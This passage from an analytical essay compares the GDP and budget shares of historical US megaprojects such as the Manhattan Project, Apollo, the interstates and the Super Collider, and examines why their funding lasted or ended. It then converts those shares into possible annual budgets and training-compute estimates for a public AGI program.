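A smaller problem with the interstate row is that FHWA's figures could be for fiscal or calendar years. A Treasury report to Congress, reproduced in the Eno Center for Transportation's *HTF Annual Reports 1957 2019* (2023), estimated interstate spending in FY1957 at $300 million, while FHWA's figure for 1957 is $439 million. Spending was rising quickly, so the higher figure may mean that FHWA used calendar years, but the Treasury's estimate could also have been too low.

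### The Atomic Energy Commission's expansion

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's bomb plants at the start of 1947. Its financial report for FY1954 lists yearly payments for both its own program and the wartime project. The report shows wartime payments peaking in FY1945 at $858.6 million, within 0.2% of the figure from the monthly accounts. This is further evidence against the Congressional Research Service's date of 1946 for the peak.

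The table below continues the series with figures from the Bureau of the Budget's *The Federal Budget in Brief 1957* (1956), which are within 2% of the AEC's for the three years both cover. The shares use GDP and outlays from the American Presidency Project.

| Fiscal year | Spending ($ million) | % of GDP | % of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 (Manhattan Project) | 857 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
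| 1948 | 478 | 0.18 | 1.60 |
| 1950 | 534 | 0.19 | 1.25 |
| 1951 | 920 | 0.28 | 2.02 |
| 1952 | 1,669 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| 1953 | 1,813 | 0.47 | 2.38 |
| 1954 | 1,931 | 0.50 | 2.72 |
| 1955 | 1,857 | 0.46 | 2.71 |
| 1956 (estimate) | 1,715 | 0.39 | 2.43 |
| 1957 (estimate) | 1,945 | 0.42 | 2.54 |

At its peak in FY1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took 1.3 times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP and three times its share of federal outlays. Both AEC shares were also slightly above Apollo's peaks. The AEC's cumulative share from 1947 to FY1954 was 2.4% of a year's GDP, and the next three years would bring it to about 3.7%, more than Apollo's 3.25%.

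Most of this money was for weapons. In FY1954 the production of uranium, plutonium and other nuclear materials, together with the weapons themselves, made up 81% of the AEC's operating costs for production, research and development. The rest went to reactor development, physics, biology and medicine.

The increase came from a building program. In a May 1952 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, reproduced by the Truman Library (1952), President Truman put the capital cost of a planned expansion at about $4.2 billion, down from a first estimate of $5.4 billion, including power plants that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, would build. This expansion alone would have cost 1.1% of FY1953 GDP, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's cumulative share.

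Truman asked for nearly $3.1 billion for the expansion in FY1953 but expected to spend only about $650 million of it that year. Congress appropriated $4.14 billion for the AEC in FY1953, or 1.08% of GDP, and $1.04 billion in FY1954, or 0.27%, but the agency's payments barely changed between the two years. Measuring by appropriations would put the AEC's peak a year early and at more than twice its actual level of spending.

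The construction industry faced heavier demands than the share of GDP suggests. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Eleventh Semiannual Report* put its plants at 3% of the country's building expenditure in the second half of 1951. In late 1954 about 136,000 people worked on construction and operations, more than the Manhattan Project's peak of 125,310.

Atomic energy spending stayed high after most of the plants were finished. According to the Bureau of the Budget, construction spending fell from $1.1 billion in FY1954 to an estimated $0.3 billion in FY1956. But total spending fell by only $0.2 billion, because operating costs rose by almost as much as construction spending fell. By contrast, the Manhattan Project's spending dropped 58% in one fiscal year after the Second World War.

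When the AEC marked its tenth anniversary, Time magazine reported that the country was spending $2 billion a year on its nuclear plants and laboratories, as much as the original bomb had cost. That is true in dollars, but GDP had roughly doubled since the war, so a year of the AEC's spending was less than half the cost of the bomb project as a share of GDP.

### What "Atomic Audit" counted

The AEC paid for nuclear material and warheads, while the armed services paid for most of the delivery systems. *Atomic Audit*, a Brookings study completed in 1998, tried to add up all spending on nuclear weapons. Its editor, Stephen Schwartz, estimates that the total from 1940 to 1996 was at least $5.5 trillion in 1996 prices, or 29% of military spending and almost 11% of all federal spending over the period.

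Federal outlays averaged about 20% of GDP in those years, so 11% of them is roughly 2% of GDP a year. The conversion is crude because the study adds up inflation-adjusted dollars instead of yearly shares, but it implies a cumulative share of more than 100% of one year's GDP, over ten times the interstates' share.

The breakdown below comes from NTI's *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996*. Its $5.8 trillion total includes about $340 billion of expected future costs for cleanup and dismantling.

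| Category | $ billion (1996 prices) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying the weapons: bombers, missiles, submarines and other carriers | 3,241 | 55.7% |
| Defending against nuclear attack | 937 | 16.1% |
| Targeting and control | 831 | 14.3% |
| Developing, testing and building warheads | 409 | 7.0% |
| Nuclear waste and cleanup | 365 | 6.3% |
| Dismantling | 31 | 0.5% |
| Compensation, secrecy and congressional oversight | 6 | 0.1% |

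Bombers, missiles and submarines dominate the total because the United States bought them in large numbers, replaced them with newer types and paid to operate them for decades. According to Schwartz, it built 4,700 strategic bombers, 6,125 strategic ballistic missiles and 59 ballistic missile submarines. Warheads also need far less upkeep than crewed submarines.

Equipment with both nuclear and conventional uses was the hardest to account for. More than a third of US warheads were meant for fighter aircraft, artillery, ships and other forces that also fought with conventional weapons, and the Pentagon did not separately record the nuclear share of those forces' costs. The study assigned 15% of the cost of these "general purpose forces" to nuclear weapons. This came to $1.2 trillion, more than a fifth of the $5.5 trillion total.

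That 15% is a judgment, and the overall shares depend on it. Without the $1.2 trillion it adds, nuclear weapons would be about 23% of military spending and 8% of federal spending. Doubling the allocation to 30% would raise the shares to about 36% and 13%. Schwartz considers 15% conservative and cites an analyst who thought more than half of these forces' budget was nuclear-related between 1953 and 1960.

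Including the $937 billion for defense against nuclear attack is more questionable. Air defense, civil defense and submarine hunting were responses to Soviet weapons, and the United States would have wanted some of them even if it had had no nuclear weapons of its own. Leaving this category out would lower the share of federal spending from almost 11% to about 9%.

The choice of period, by contrast, lowers the nuclear share of military spending. The 29% figure includes the Second World War, which cost about $3.3 trillion in 1996 prices and in which the bomb project was a tiny part of military spending. Without the war, the share is about 35%.

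The $409 billion spent on warheads is the category closest to the Manhattan Project. It was about 0.8% of federal spending over the whole period, a little below the Manhattan Project's 0.92% in its peak year. Most of the difference between 0.8% and almost 11% comes from counting the means of delivering the bombs.

### Bombers, tanks and shells in the Second World War

The B-29s modified to carry the atomic bombs dropped on Japan added only about 2% to the Manhattan Project's cost, but counting the entire B-29 program would more than double it.

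The B-29 was a long-range heavy bomber and probably the most expensive weapon program of the war. Flight Journal puts its design and production at $3 billion. Nuclear Companion's *How much did the Boeing B-29 Superfortress cost?* gives $3.7 billion for 3,943 aircraft. These totals equal 1.3% to 1.6% of FY1945 GDP, compared with just under 1% for the Manhattan Project. Yearly figures are hard to find, but if spending was as concentrated in its peak year as the Manhattan Project's, it reached about 0.5% to 0.6% of GDP that year.

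FAS's *B-29 Superfortress* describes the aircraft's development as a program that rivaled the Manhattan Project in size and expense. According to Nuclear Companion, development had cost about $9 million when the first B-29 flew in September 1942, or 0.2% of the eventual $3.7 billion. Engineers kept changing the design after that flight, but most of the money bought aircraft.

Ordinary weapons took larger shares than either program. Brookings compares the bomb project's cost through August 1945 with Army spending on several kinds of weapon from 1942 to 1945. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes the same price conversion for every row and spreads the cost evenly over four years.

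| Item | $ billion (1996 prices) | Multiple of the bomb project | Average share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 64.0 | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Artillery | 37.6 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| Bombs, mines and grenades | 31.5 | 1.6 | 0.3% |
| Small arms, without ammunition | 24.0 | 1.2 | 0.3% |
| Atomic bomb project | 20.0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

Tanks averaged about 0.7% of GDP over four years, well above the share that any of the six projects took in its peak year. Together, the four kinds of ordinary weapon took about 1.7% of GDP a year, but made up less than 5% of the total cost of the war.

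### Is repeated production a fair comparison?

Spending on tanks, bombers and warheads shows that the United States has devoted more than 0.8% of GDP to a single purpose for long periods. This spending is weaker evidence about a project with an end point, because the government can choose how many weapons to buy. At the end of World War II, it canceled orders for 5,092 more B-29s. At $495,780 each, the price of the last model, those planes would have added about $2.5 billion to the program's cost without making the B-29 any harder to develop.

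The nuclear arsenal had no natural stopping point either. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, estimated that 720 warheads on submarines would be enough to deter an attack, according to Schwartz. The country already had six times as many. Around the same time, the Army's head of research asked for 151,000 warheads for the Army alone. The services had little reason to ask for fewer, because the AEC paid for the warheads from its own budget.

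Repeated production also carries less risk for the buyer. Each finished tank is useful even if Congress cancels the next one, whereas a Moon program canceled halfway does not achieve its goal. Production also gets cheaper with practice. Nuclear Companion reports that the first hundred B-29s took 157,000 hours of labor each and that the figure had fallen to 30,000 by 1944. A government can judge the next batch by the cost and performance of the last one, which it cannot do for a machine that has never been built.

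The two kinds of spending are harder to separate for the atomic bomb, because the Manhattan Project's plants kept running under the AEC. Combined spending by the project and the AEC fell to a postwar low of 0.14% of GDP in FY1947 and passed its wartime peak five years later. Counted as one program, they had a cumulative share of about 3.4% by FY1954, slightly more than Apollo's.

The AEC's expansion is probably the fairest of these comparisons because, much like the Manhattan Project, it had a fixed list of plants and an estimated cost. It suggests a peak of about 0.5% of GDP, close to Apollo's. Total spending on the nuclear arsenal is a better guide to what a government will pay each year to maintain and replace something it considers essential to its defense. A public AGI program could involve both kinds of spending if it had to build large data centers and then keep replacing their chips.

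The six projects cannot establish an upper limit, even for programs with an end point. They are an incomplete list of famous cases, and nothing in their accounts suggests that they took as much as the economy could support.

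## Why did funding for these programs last or stop?

A small budget does not protect a program from cancellation. Congress funded Apollo, which cost 0.43% of GDP in FY1966, through six Moon landings. It canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, in a year when it would have cost about 0.009% of GDP. The outcomes depended less on budget size than on why legislators wanted each program, who received the money and how costs changed once work had begun.

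### Secret money for the bomb

At the end of 1942, Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to approve a full-scale bomb program and advised him to ask Congress for $315 million to spend at his own discretion. Defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy," Bush wrote in a letter quoted in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011). He also feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction.

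The War Department first paid for the Manhattan Project from "Engineer Service-Army," a budget category for the Army's engineers, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The department later also used "Expediting Production," a fund supervised by Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson. These ordinary accounts were big enough to hide the project while it was small. But its managers expected to need at least $600 million for FY1945, about 0.27% of that year's GDP, and decided that a few legislators would have to know about it.

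On February 18, 1944, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House. Stimson told them what the project had cost so far and what it would need in total. Bush described the science and the likely power of the bomb, and Marshall explained how it might help win the war. The three legislators promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators received a similar briefing in June.

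The Congressional Research Service, relying partly on General Groves's memoirs, reports instead that the leaders "remained completely in the dark." The counterintelligence history is probably more reliable on this point because it describes what each official told the leaders and quotes Bush's account of the meeting.

Other members of Congress knew almost nothing about the project. In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for it under the heading "expediting production," according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson. She read the floor debates on the bill and found no discussion of that item. The sum is close to the $857 million the project spent in FY1945.

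The arrangement was under strain within a year. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, wrote that Congress was growing impatient with the project's size and cost. A workforce of 120,000 was hard to conceal, and members were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents. In a closed session that February, he told a House subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion, but declined to answer several questions. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

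Engel agreed not to object on the House floor, but only in return for a promise that he could visit some of the sites. In May 1945 he and four other members spent two days at Oak Ridge, and they returned ready to support the FY1946 request.

Congress's funding of the Manhattan Project is weak evidence of what it would accept openly in peacetime. Most members never weighed the bomb against other uses of the money, because they did not know about it. They voted on a war budget of which the project took less than 1%, and most accepted their leaders' word that the secret items were necessary. The government had also asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. Even with this secrecy, officials had to tell more members about the project after about a year and a half of heavy spending, and the war ended soon afterward. The Atomic Energy Commission's expansion in the early 1950s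 is a better guide to what Congress would openly approve at a similar share of GDP, although it took place largely during the Korean War.

### Apollo's budget and its popularity

Kennedy publicly asked Congress to fund Apollo in a 1961 speech, which Dreier quotes. He warned that the program would last many years and carry "very heavy costs," and that if the country was unwilling to bear them, it should decide so at once. Apollo's obligations more than tripled between FY1962 and FY1964. NASA's own staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964.

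Kennedy's reasons for funding Apollo were narrower than his speeches suggested. In November 1962 he told James Webb, NASA's administrator, that the spending made sense only if it got Americans to the Moon before the Russians. "I am not that interested in space," he added, on a tape quoted in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003). Launius also collected polls from the period, which do not support the common belief that Apollo was popular.

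| When | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the 1960s | Whether the government was spending too much on space | 45% to 60% thought so |
| 1961 to 1970 | "Would you favor or oppose US government spending to send astronauts to the Moon?" | More than half in favor only in October 1965 |
| Summer 1965 | Whether to cut or increase the space budget | One-third for a cut, 16% for an increase |
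| About the end of 1968 | Whether to cut or increase the space budget | 40% for a cut, 14% for an increase |
| July 1969 | Whether Apollo was worth its cost | 53% thought so, the only majority of the decade |

Launius warns that poll answers depended heavily on the question. More people thought the government was spending too much on space than wanted a smaller space budget. He also states that about 80% of the public has favored the status quo in space funding since 1965, but this is hard to reconcile with his own figures for that summer. A third wanted a cut and 16% wanted an increase, so at most about half wanted no change.

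The polls all suggest that Apollo did not depend on public enthusiasm. Congress kept paying for it while most people doubted it was worth the money. Launius concludes that the government carried out the program for Cold War reasons and needed only the public's acquiescence.

### How much of Apollo's decline was planned?

NASA's spending peaked in FY1966, three years before the first Moon landing. Apollo obligations stayed roughly level through FY1967, then fell 43% by FY1970.

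Much of that fall would have happened with any level of support. NASA had committed nearly all of Apollo's construction money by FY1965, and by the first landing it had finished designing the rockets and spacecraft and mainly had to fly them. Public opinion also changed too little to explain such a steep fall, since the share of people who wanted a smaller space budget rose only from a third to 40%.

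The later decline in NASA's funding is clearer evidence that it had lost political support. With that support, NASA could have moved its engineers and money to another large project as Apollo ran down. Instead, its share of federal outlays fell by more than half between FY1966 and FY1970, and Launius shows that it later hovered around 1%. In 1970 NASA canceled the last three Moon landings it had planned. Newsweek, which Launius quotes, blamed the Vietnam War and the condition of the poor and the cities, which made spaceflight look self-indulgent.

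The two causes cannot be separated cleanly. A reasonable reading is that funding fell before the first landing mostly because development was ending, and that nothing of similar size replaced Apollo because support had been lost.

### Artemis, a small budget that lasted

Artemis, NASA's current program to return astronauts to the Moon, has received low but steady funding. Dreier puts it at about $6 billion a year since 2017, adjusted for inflation, or one-seventh of what Apollo received in its peak year. Artemis funding is about 0.02% of GDP in FY2026, less than one-twentieth of Apollo's share in FY1966.

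For most of its existence, Artemis received about the same amount each year, whatever problems it faced. Apollo's early surge in funding let NASA work on many design problems at once, which Dreier considers more important than the difference in total cost. NASA now has advantages it lacked in the 1960s, including a commercial space industry and facilities that are already built. Even so, as of March 2026, the first Artemis landing was projected for 2028, eleven years after the program began, compared with eight years for Apollo. Steady funding also did not prevent about a fifth of NASA's staff from leaving in 2025.

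Two published sources define the $105 billion total for Artemis differently. Dreier projects that the program will spend about that much from 2017 to the first landing, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo up to Apollo 11. The Planetary Society's *Apollo vs. Artemis Spending* gives $105 billion as the amount that had been spent by the time of the first attempt at a crewed launch, counting the rocket and crew capsule from their beginnings, years before Artemis existed. The broader definition probably fits the figure better, because $6 billion a year from 2017 to 2028 would come to only about $66 billion.

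### The Super Collider, canceled at 0.009% of GDP

The Superconducting Super Collider would have been the largest particle accelerator in the world, with a 54-mile ring south of Dallas. The administration requested $640 million for it in FY1994, which was 0.009% of GDP (about $7.2 trillion) and 0.04% of federal outlays (about $1.46 trillion).

The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider doubled in six years. The Department of Energy (DOE) reported $5.3 billion in 1987 and $8.25 billion in 1991. By June 1993 the cost was certain to exceed $11 billion, according to testimony from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress (Rezendes, 1993, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*). About $1.2 billion of the increase since 1991 was for items that DOE had left out of its estimate, including $543 million for the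 detectors. At least $1.6 billion came from a plan to spend less each year and finish three years later.

Cutting the collider's annual budget raised its total cost because the laboratory had to pay overheads for longer while prices rose. The laboratory calculated that a limit of $650 million a year in federal money would add 18 months and $570 million. With a limit of $550 million, it could not finish under its existing plans, since overheads and inflation would eventually absorb most of the money. The president's budget projected $551 million for FY1995 and allowed for completion only by assuming an increase to $812 million in FY1998, which a later Congress would have had to approve.

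The collider lost its majority in the House within four years. In 1989, members voted 331 to 92 to proceed with construction (Riordan, *A bridge too far*, 2016). They voted to stop it by 280 to 150 in June 1993 (AIP, *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station*, 1993) and by 282 to 143 that October. The Senate then voted 89 to 11 for the bill that ended the project, but the bill covered a whole energy and water budget, so the vote does not measure senators' views of the collider.

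By then the project had spent about $2 billion, including money from Texas, and was about one-fifth complete. Workers had dug 11 miles of the main tunnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*. The cancellation saved nothing in its first year because Congress still provided the $640 million, to close out contracts instead of continuing construction.

### Why so small a share was still a target

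The collider was a small part of the federal budget, but it competed with other research for a much smaller pool of money. *Large Nondefense R&D Projects in the Budget* (Moore and Webre 1991), a Congressional Budget Office study, examined the collider, NASA's space station and other large civilian research projects. Under the administration's plan, the three largest would take 15% of civilian research spending by 1996, up from 8% in 1991. If Congress froze the budget for science, space and technology at its 1991 level but funded these three in full, the other programs in that budget would get 45% less than the administration had proposed. Several prominent scientists in other fields objected in newspapers and congressional hearings.

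Cutting the collider also had symbolic value that did not depend on the project's size. A spokesman for the laboratory said the project had become a symbol of deficit cutting. *Looking Back* (1993), an American Institute of Physics analysis published a week after the final House vote, listed the budget deficit, rising costs, poor bookkeeping and missing foreign money among the reasons for the collider's defeat. DOE had sought $1.7 billion from other countries but received about $15 million by December 1992.

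AIP also pointed to the large class of new House members elected on promises to cut spending. Of the 113 who voted, 81 opposed the collider. But they did not decide the outcome, because longer-serving members had also turned against the project and opposed it by 201 to 111. That was 64% against, compared with 66% in the House as a whole.

Few voters know what a program costs, so they are unlikely to defend it for being cheap. Launius reports that in 1997 Americans estimated NASA's share of the federal budget at 20% on average, when the true share was below 1%.

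The American contribution to ITER was smaller than the Super Collider's budget, and the United States interrupted it twice. It left the project in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. For FY2008 the administration requested $160 million, about 0.001% of GDP, but Congress provided about $11 million. Funding resumed the next year. ITER survived both interruptions because other governments kept paying for it, whereas the Super Collider had no foreign partner able to replace the American money.

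### Energy research and the price of oil

Federal funding for energy technology research grew quickly after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and peaked at 0.1% of GDP in FY1980. It averaged about $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980 in 2008 prices, according to CRS. CRS's figures imply an average of about $2.7 billion a year for the other 29 years from 1974 to 2008.

The decline in research funding broadly followed the price of oil, which had fallen sharply by 1986, but price cannot be the whole explanation. Moore and Webre attribute the fall in funding in the first half of the 1980s to changes in energy policy, and the steepest drop in oil prices came later. When oil became expensive again between 2004 and 2008, research funding did not rise as it had in the 1970s.

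CRS contrasts energy research with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, each of which had one clear goal. Energy programs were supposed to diversify the country's energy supplies, protect the environment and produce technology that companies could sell, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, so it did not need to find a buyer or match a competitor's price.

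The government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large plants that private companies considered too risky to build alone. The plants would make substitutes for oil and natural gas, mainly from coal and oil shale. Customers could buy ordinary oil instead, so once oil was cheap, a plant could work as designed and still lose money. The program ended in 1986. Besides cheap oil, CRS cites environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration.

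A public AGI program could face the same problem if the government justified its cost by the value of its products and private companies offered similar systems for less. The risk would be lower if the government wanted the systems mainly for its own use.

### Which explanations fit the cases?

The table below compares each program's share of GDP and cost growth with what happened to its funding. The growth figures use different price bases and starting points, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

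| Program | Share of GDP | Latest or final cost as a multiple of an early estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.38% (FY1945) | nearly 9 by the end of 1944 | Completed |
| Apollo | 0.48% (FY1964) | 1.3 | Completed, with the last landings canceled |
| Interstate highways | 0.44% (1964) | 4.8, much of it inflation | Largely completed, over about four decades |
| Energy research | 0.1% (FY1980) | no fixed total | Cut back in the 1980s |
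| Super Collider | 0.009% (FY1994 request) | 2.1 | Canceled |
| Human Genome Project | 0.0040% (FY2002) | about 1 | Completed |
| LHC | about 0.003% (average) | 1.5 | Completed |
| ITER, US contribution | 0.0011% (FY2014) | 2 to 3 | Interrupted twice, continuing |

The Manhattan Project grew quickly because of fear of a German bomb, and Apollo because of fear of Soviet success in space. Fear of the Soviet Union also helped sustain spending on nuclear weapons for decades. But programs could grow quickly without a military threat. Interstate highway spending more than tripled as a share of GDP between 1957 and 1959 because it was funded by a fuel tax and the highways were popular. President Carter called the response to the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war," but the sense of danger faded when oil became cheaper. The Super Collider lost part of its purpose when the Cold War ended,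 since the Reagan administration had promoted it as a way to restore American leadership in physics.

Threat therefore explains a program's early growth better than its survival. Kennedy's remarks to Webb suggest that if a program's main purpose is to beat a rival, the case for continuing weakens once the race is won or the rival drops out.

Programs with a clear end point usually kept their funding until they reached it, as Apollo, the Manhattan Project, the genome project and the LHC did. Energy research had no end point, so legislators could cut it without leaving anything visibly unfinished. The main exception is the Super Collider, which had a goal as definite as Apollo's but lost its funding from Congress with a fifth of the work done. An end point also gives Congress a natural time to stop paying, which helps explain why NASA's budget did not recover after the Moon landings.

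**Dedicated revenue.** The interstate program was the only one with its own tax, and it received a large share of GDP for longer than the others. But the tax did not prevent a shortfall in 1959. Apollo relied on annual appropriations alone and still spent more than 0.3% of GDP for six years. Dedicated money seems more useful after the initial enthusiasm has passed. Moore and Webre considered a weaker version, in which Congress would appropriate several years' money at once so agencies could keep to an efficient schedule. They cautioned that, in defense, this had worked better for buying weapons than for developing new technology.

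CERN's member governments oversee the laboratory through a council that usually works by consensus. Riordan argues that this arrangement protected the Large Hadron Collider from the annual funding fights that the Super Collider faced. CERN had also secured commitments from more than 20 countries before it approved the full machine in 1996.

The strongest evidence that spending across many districts helped programs last is the contrast between the Super Collider and the space station. The American Institute of Physics noted that the two had many of the same problems, but that the station supported far more jobs in more places. The station survived in the House by a single vote in the same week as the June 1993 vote against the collider. The collider's spokesman said the project was big enough to be visible but employed too few people for the jobs to outweigh the case for canceling it. Interstate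 highway money went to every state, which also fits this explanation.

Geography alone cannot explain why the House's support for the collider changed between 1989 and 1993. DOE had chosen Texas in November 1988, so the House already knew where the money would go when it backed the collider by more than three to one in 1989. The space station survived by one vote, which suggests that its widespread jobs were only just enough to save it. The Manhattan Project did not need a coalition built on local jobs, because few members of Congress knew where its money went.

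Large overruns did not always lead to cancellation. The Manhattan Project exceeded its first estimate by far more than the Superconducting Super Collider did, but secrecy and war kept most legislators from objecting. The interstates also cost several times what Congress had expected, but the states kept receiving money and drivers could use each new section of road as it opened. The collider had neither advantage, and it could not have produced any science until it was finished.

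The LHC is the closest comparison to the Super Collider because it was the same kind of machine. Riordan estimates that its cost grew by about half, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. CERN's council dealt with a large overrun in 2001 without canceling the project. The LHC was also cheaper because it used an existing tunnel and an experienced laboratory, while the Americans started from an empty site. Riordan estimates that the decision to build on a new site alone added about $2 billion to the Super Collider's cost.

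He concludes that the collider was too large for one country to pursue mainly alone. The United States could afford it at 0.009% of GDP, so his argument is more convincing as a claim about political support. Every year, a few thousand physicists had to defend a project costing more than $5 billion, and it offered most members of Congress less than the space station did.

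## What would the same shares buy in AI today?

At their peak shares of GDP, the Manhattan Project and Apollo would cost about $122 billion and $138 billion a year in FY2026. Either amount would pay for roughly 3 gigawatts of new AI data centers a year. Each is about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion that five American technology companies are expected to spend on capital projects in 2026, so a public program with Apollo's share of the economy would be one of several large buyers of AI hardware.

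### Converting the peaks to 2026 dollars

The rounded shares that writers usually quote convert to a wide range of annual budgets today. As shares of GDP, the Manhattan Project's 0.4% is about $129 billion and the 0.8% for all of NASA is about $258 billion. As shares of federal outlays, the Manhattan Project's 1% is $74 billion and NASA's 4.4% is about $325 billion.

The table below uses the unrounded shares, with FY2026 GDP of about $32.2 trillion and outlays of $7.40 trillion.

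| Peak-year spending | Share of GDP | Same share of FY2026 GDP ($ billion) | Share of outlays | Same share of FY2026 outlays ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, FY1945 | 0.38% | 122 | 0.92% | 68 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, FY1954 | 0.50% | 161 | 2.72% | 201 |
| Interstate highways, 1964 | 0.44% | 141 | 2.45% | 181 |
| Apollo alone, FY1966 | 0.43% | 138 | 2.48% | 183 |
| All of NASA, FY1966 | 0.76% | 245 | 4.41% | 326 |

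Converting by outlays instead of GDP nearly halves the Manhattan Project's budget but raises every other budget by a quarter or more. The reason is that the federal government's share of the economy has changed since each program's peak:

Outlay-based budget ÷ GDP-based budget = (outlays ÷ GDP today) ÷ (outlays ÷ GDP then)

Federal outlays are now 23.0% of GDP. They were 41.0% in FY1945, so the ratio of today's share to the share then is 0.56 for the Manhattan Project. They were 17.2% in FY1966, so the same ratio for Apollo and NASA is 1.33.

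A writer can therefore use correct arithmetic to get anything from $68 billion to $326 billion a year out of "the Manhattan Project or Apollo". The figure based on the Manhattan Project's share of federal outlays is the most misleading as a peacetime budget, because it applies a share of an enormous war budget to an ordinary one.

### How AI writers have used these shares

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the comparison in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his 2024 essay series on AGI, *Situational Awareness*. He put peak spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4% of GDP each, or about $100 billion a year, and called this "surprisingly small". He did not define Apollo, but 0.4% fits the Moon program alone, not NASA as a whole. The dollar figure is rounded down, since he equates 40% of GDP with $11 trillion elsewhere in the essay, which implies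 that 0.4% was about $110 billion.

Aschenbrenner compared this with $1 trillion a year of AI investment, which he expected by 2027 and described as about 3% of GDP. That figure divides a worldwide total by American GDP. His forecast was also too cautious. His table listed about $500 billion for 2026, while Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts twice that.

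He also thought it "pretty likely" that a computing cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI. One year of spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would pay for it. Paying for the trillion-dollar cluster in his title, which he thought companies might build by about 2030, would take more than seven years of spending at Apollo's FY1966 share.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates how much computing such a project could buy. It assumes that the government would pool private computing resources and spend a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's. It uses 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project, or $122 billion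 a year, and 0.8% for Apollo, or $244 billion.

Unlike Aschenbrenner's, their higher figure is for all of NASA, and they say so when they introduce it. But their definition of a national project refers to "the Apollo program", so a reader could easily mistake $244 billion for the equivalent of Apollo alone, which would be a little over half of that.

Both of their dollar figures are still almost exactly right. GDP has grown since mid-2025, but the unrounded shares are slightly lower than 0.4% and 0.8%, and the two differences happen to cancel.

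### From $244 billion a year to a training run

Developers create an AI model by running calculations on large amounts of data, a process called training. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at NASA's peak share, followed by one 100-day training run using all the chips. The middle column below follows their calculation. The last column repeats it with September 2026 prices from a paper by the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh.

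| Step | Berg and Ho, July 2025 | September 2026 prices (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | $245 billion |
| Part spent on computing hardware | 80% | 57% |
| Hardware spending per year | $195 billion | $140 billion |
| Three years, with 30% more computing per dollar each year | × 3.99 | × 3.99 |
| Equivalent spending at first-year prices | $779 billion | $558 billion |
| Operations per second per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ |
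| Maximum speed of all the chips, operations per second | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² |
| Operations in 100 days at that speed | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |
| At 40% utilization | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 8.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Doubled for lower-precision arithmetic | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

The factor of 3.99 is 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², because a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. Utilization is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The final doubling reflects a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the chip do twice as many operations per second.

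Berg and Ho describe their result as about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run. It is closer to 5,700 times.

Epoch's price works out to roughly $45,000 for an H100, an Nvidia chip that can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a newer price of about $4 million for a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB300 chips. Nvidia rates the rack at about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second, and at that speed a dollar spent on chips buys about twice as much computing as it did in Epoch's calculation.

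The result rises by less than half, however, because chips take up a smaller part of the budget. Berg and Ho allowed 20% for everything except hardware. In Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion and holds about 1,170 of these racks. The racks account for only 57% of the cost, and the rest goes on buildings, power connections, and other computing and networking equipment. Computing per dollar of total campus cost has improved by about 46% in the fourteen months since Epoch's calculation, somewhat more than the 36% expected from growth of 30% a year.

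The choice of historical share affects the result more than the change in prices does. The updated calculation gives about 1.0 × 10²⁹ operations if it uses Apollo's share alone, and 0.9 × 10²⁹ if it uses the Manhattan Project's.

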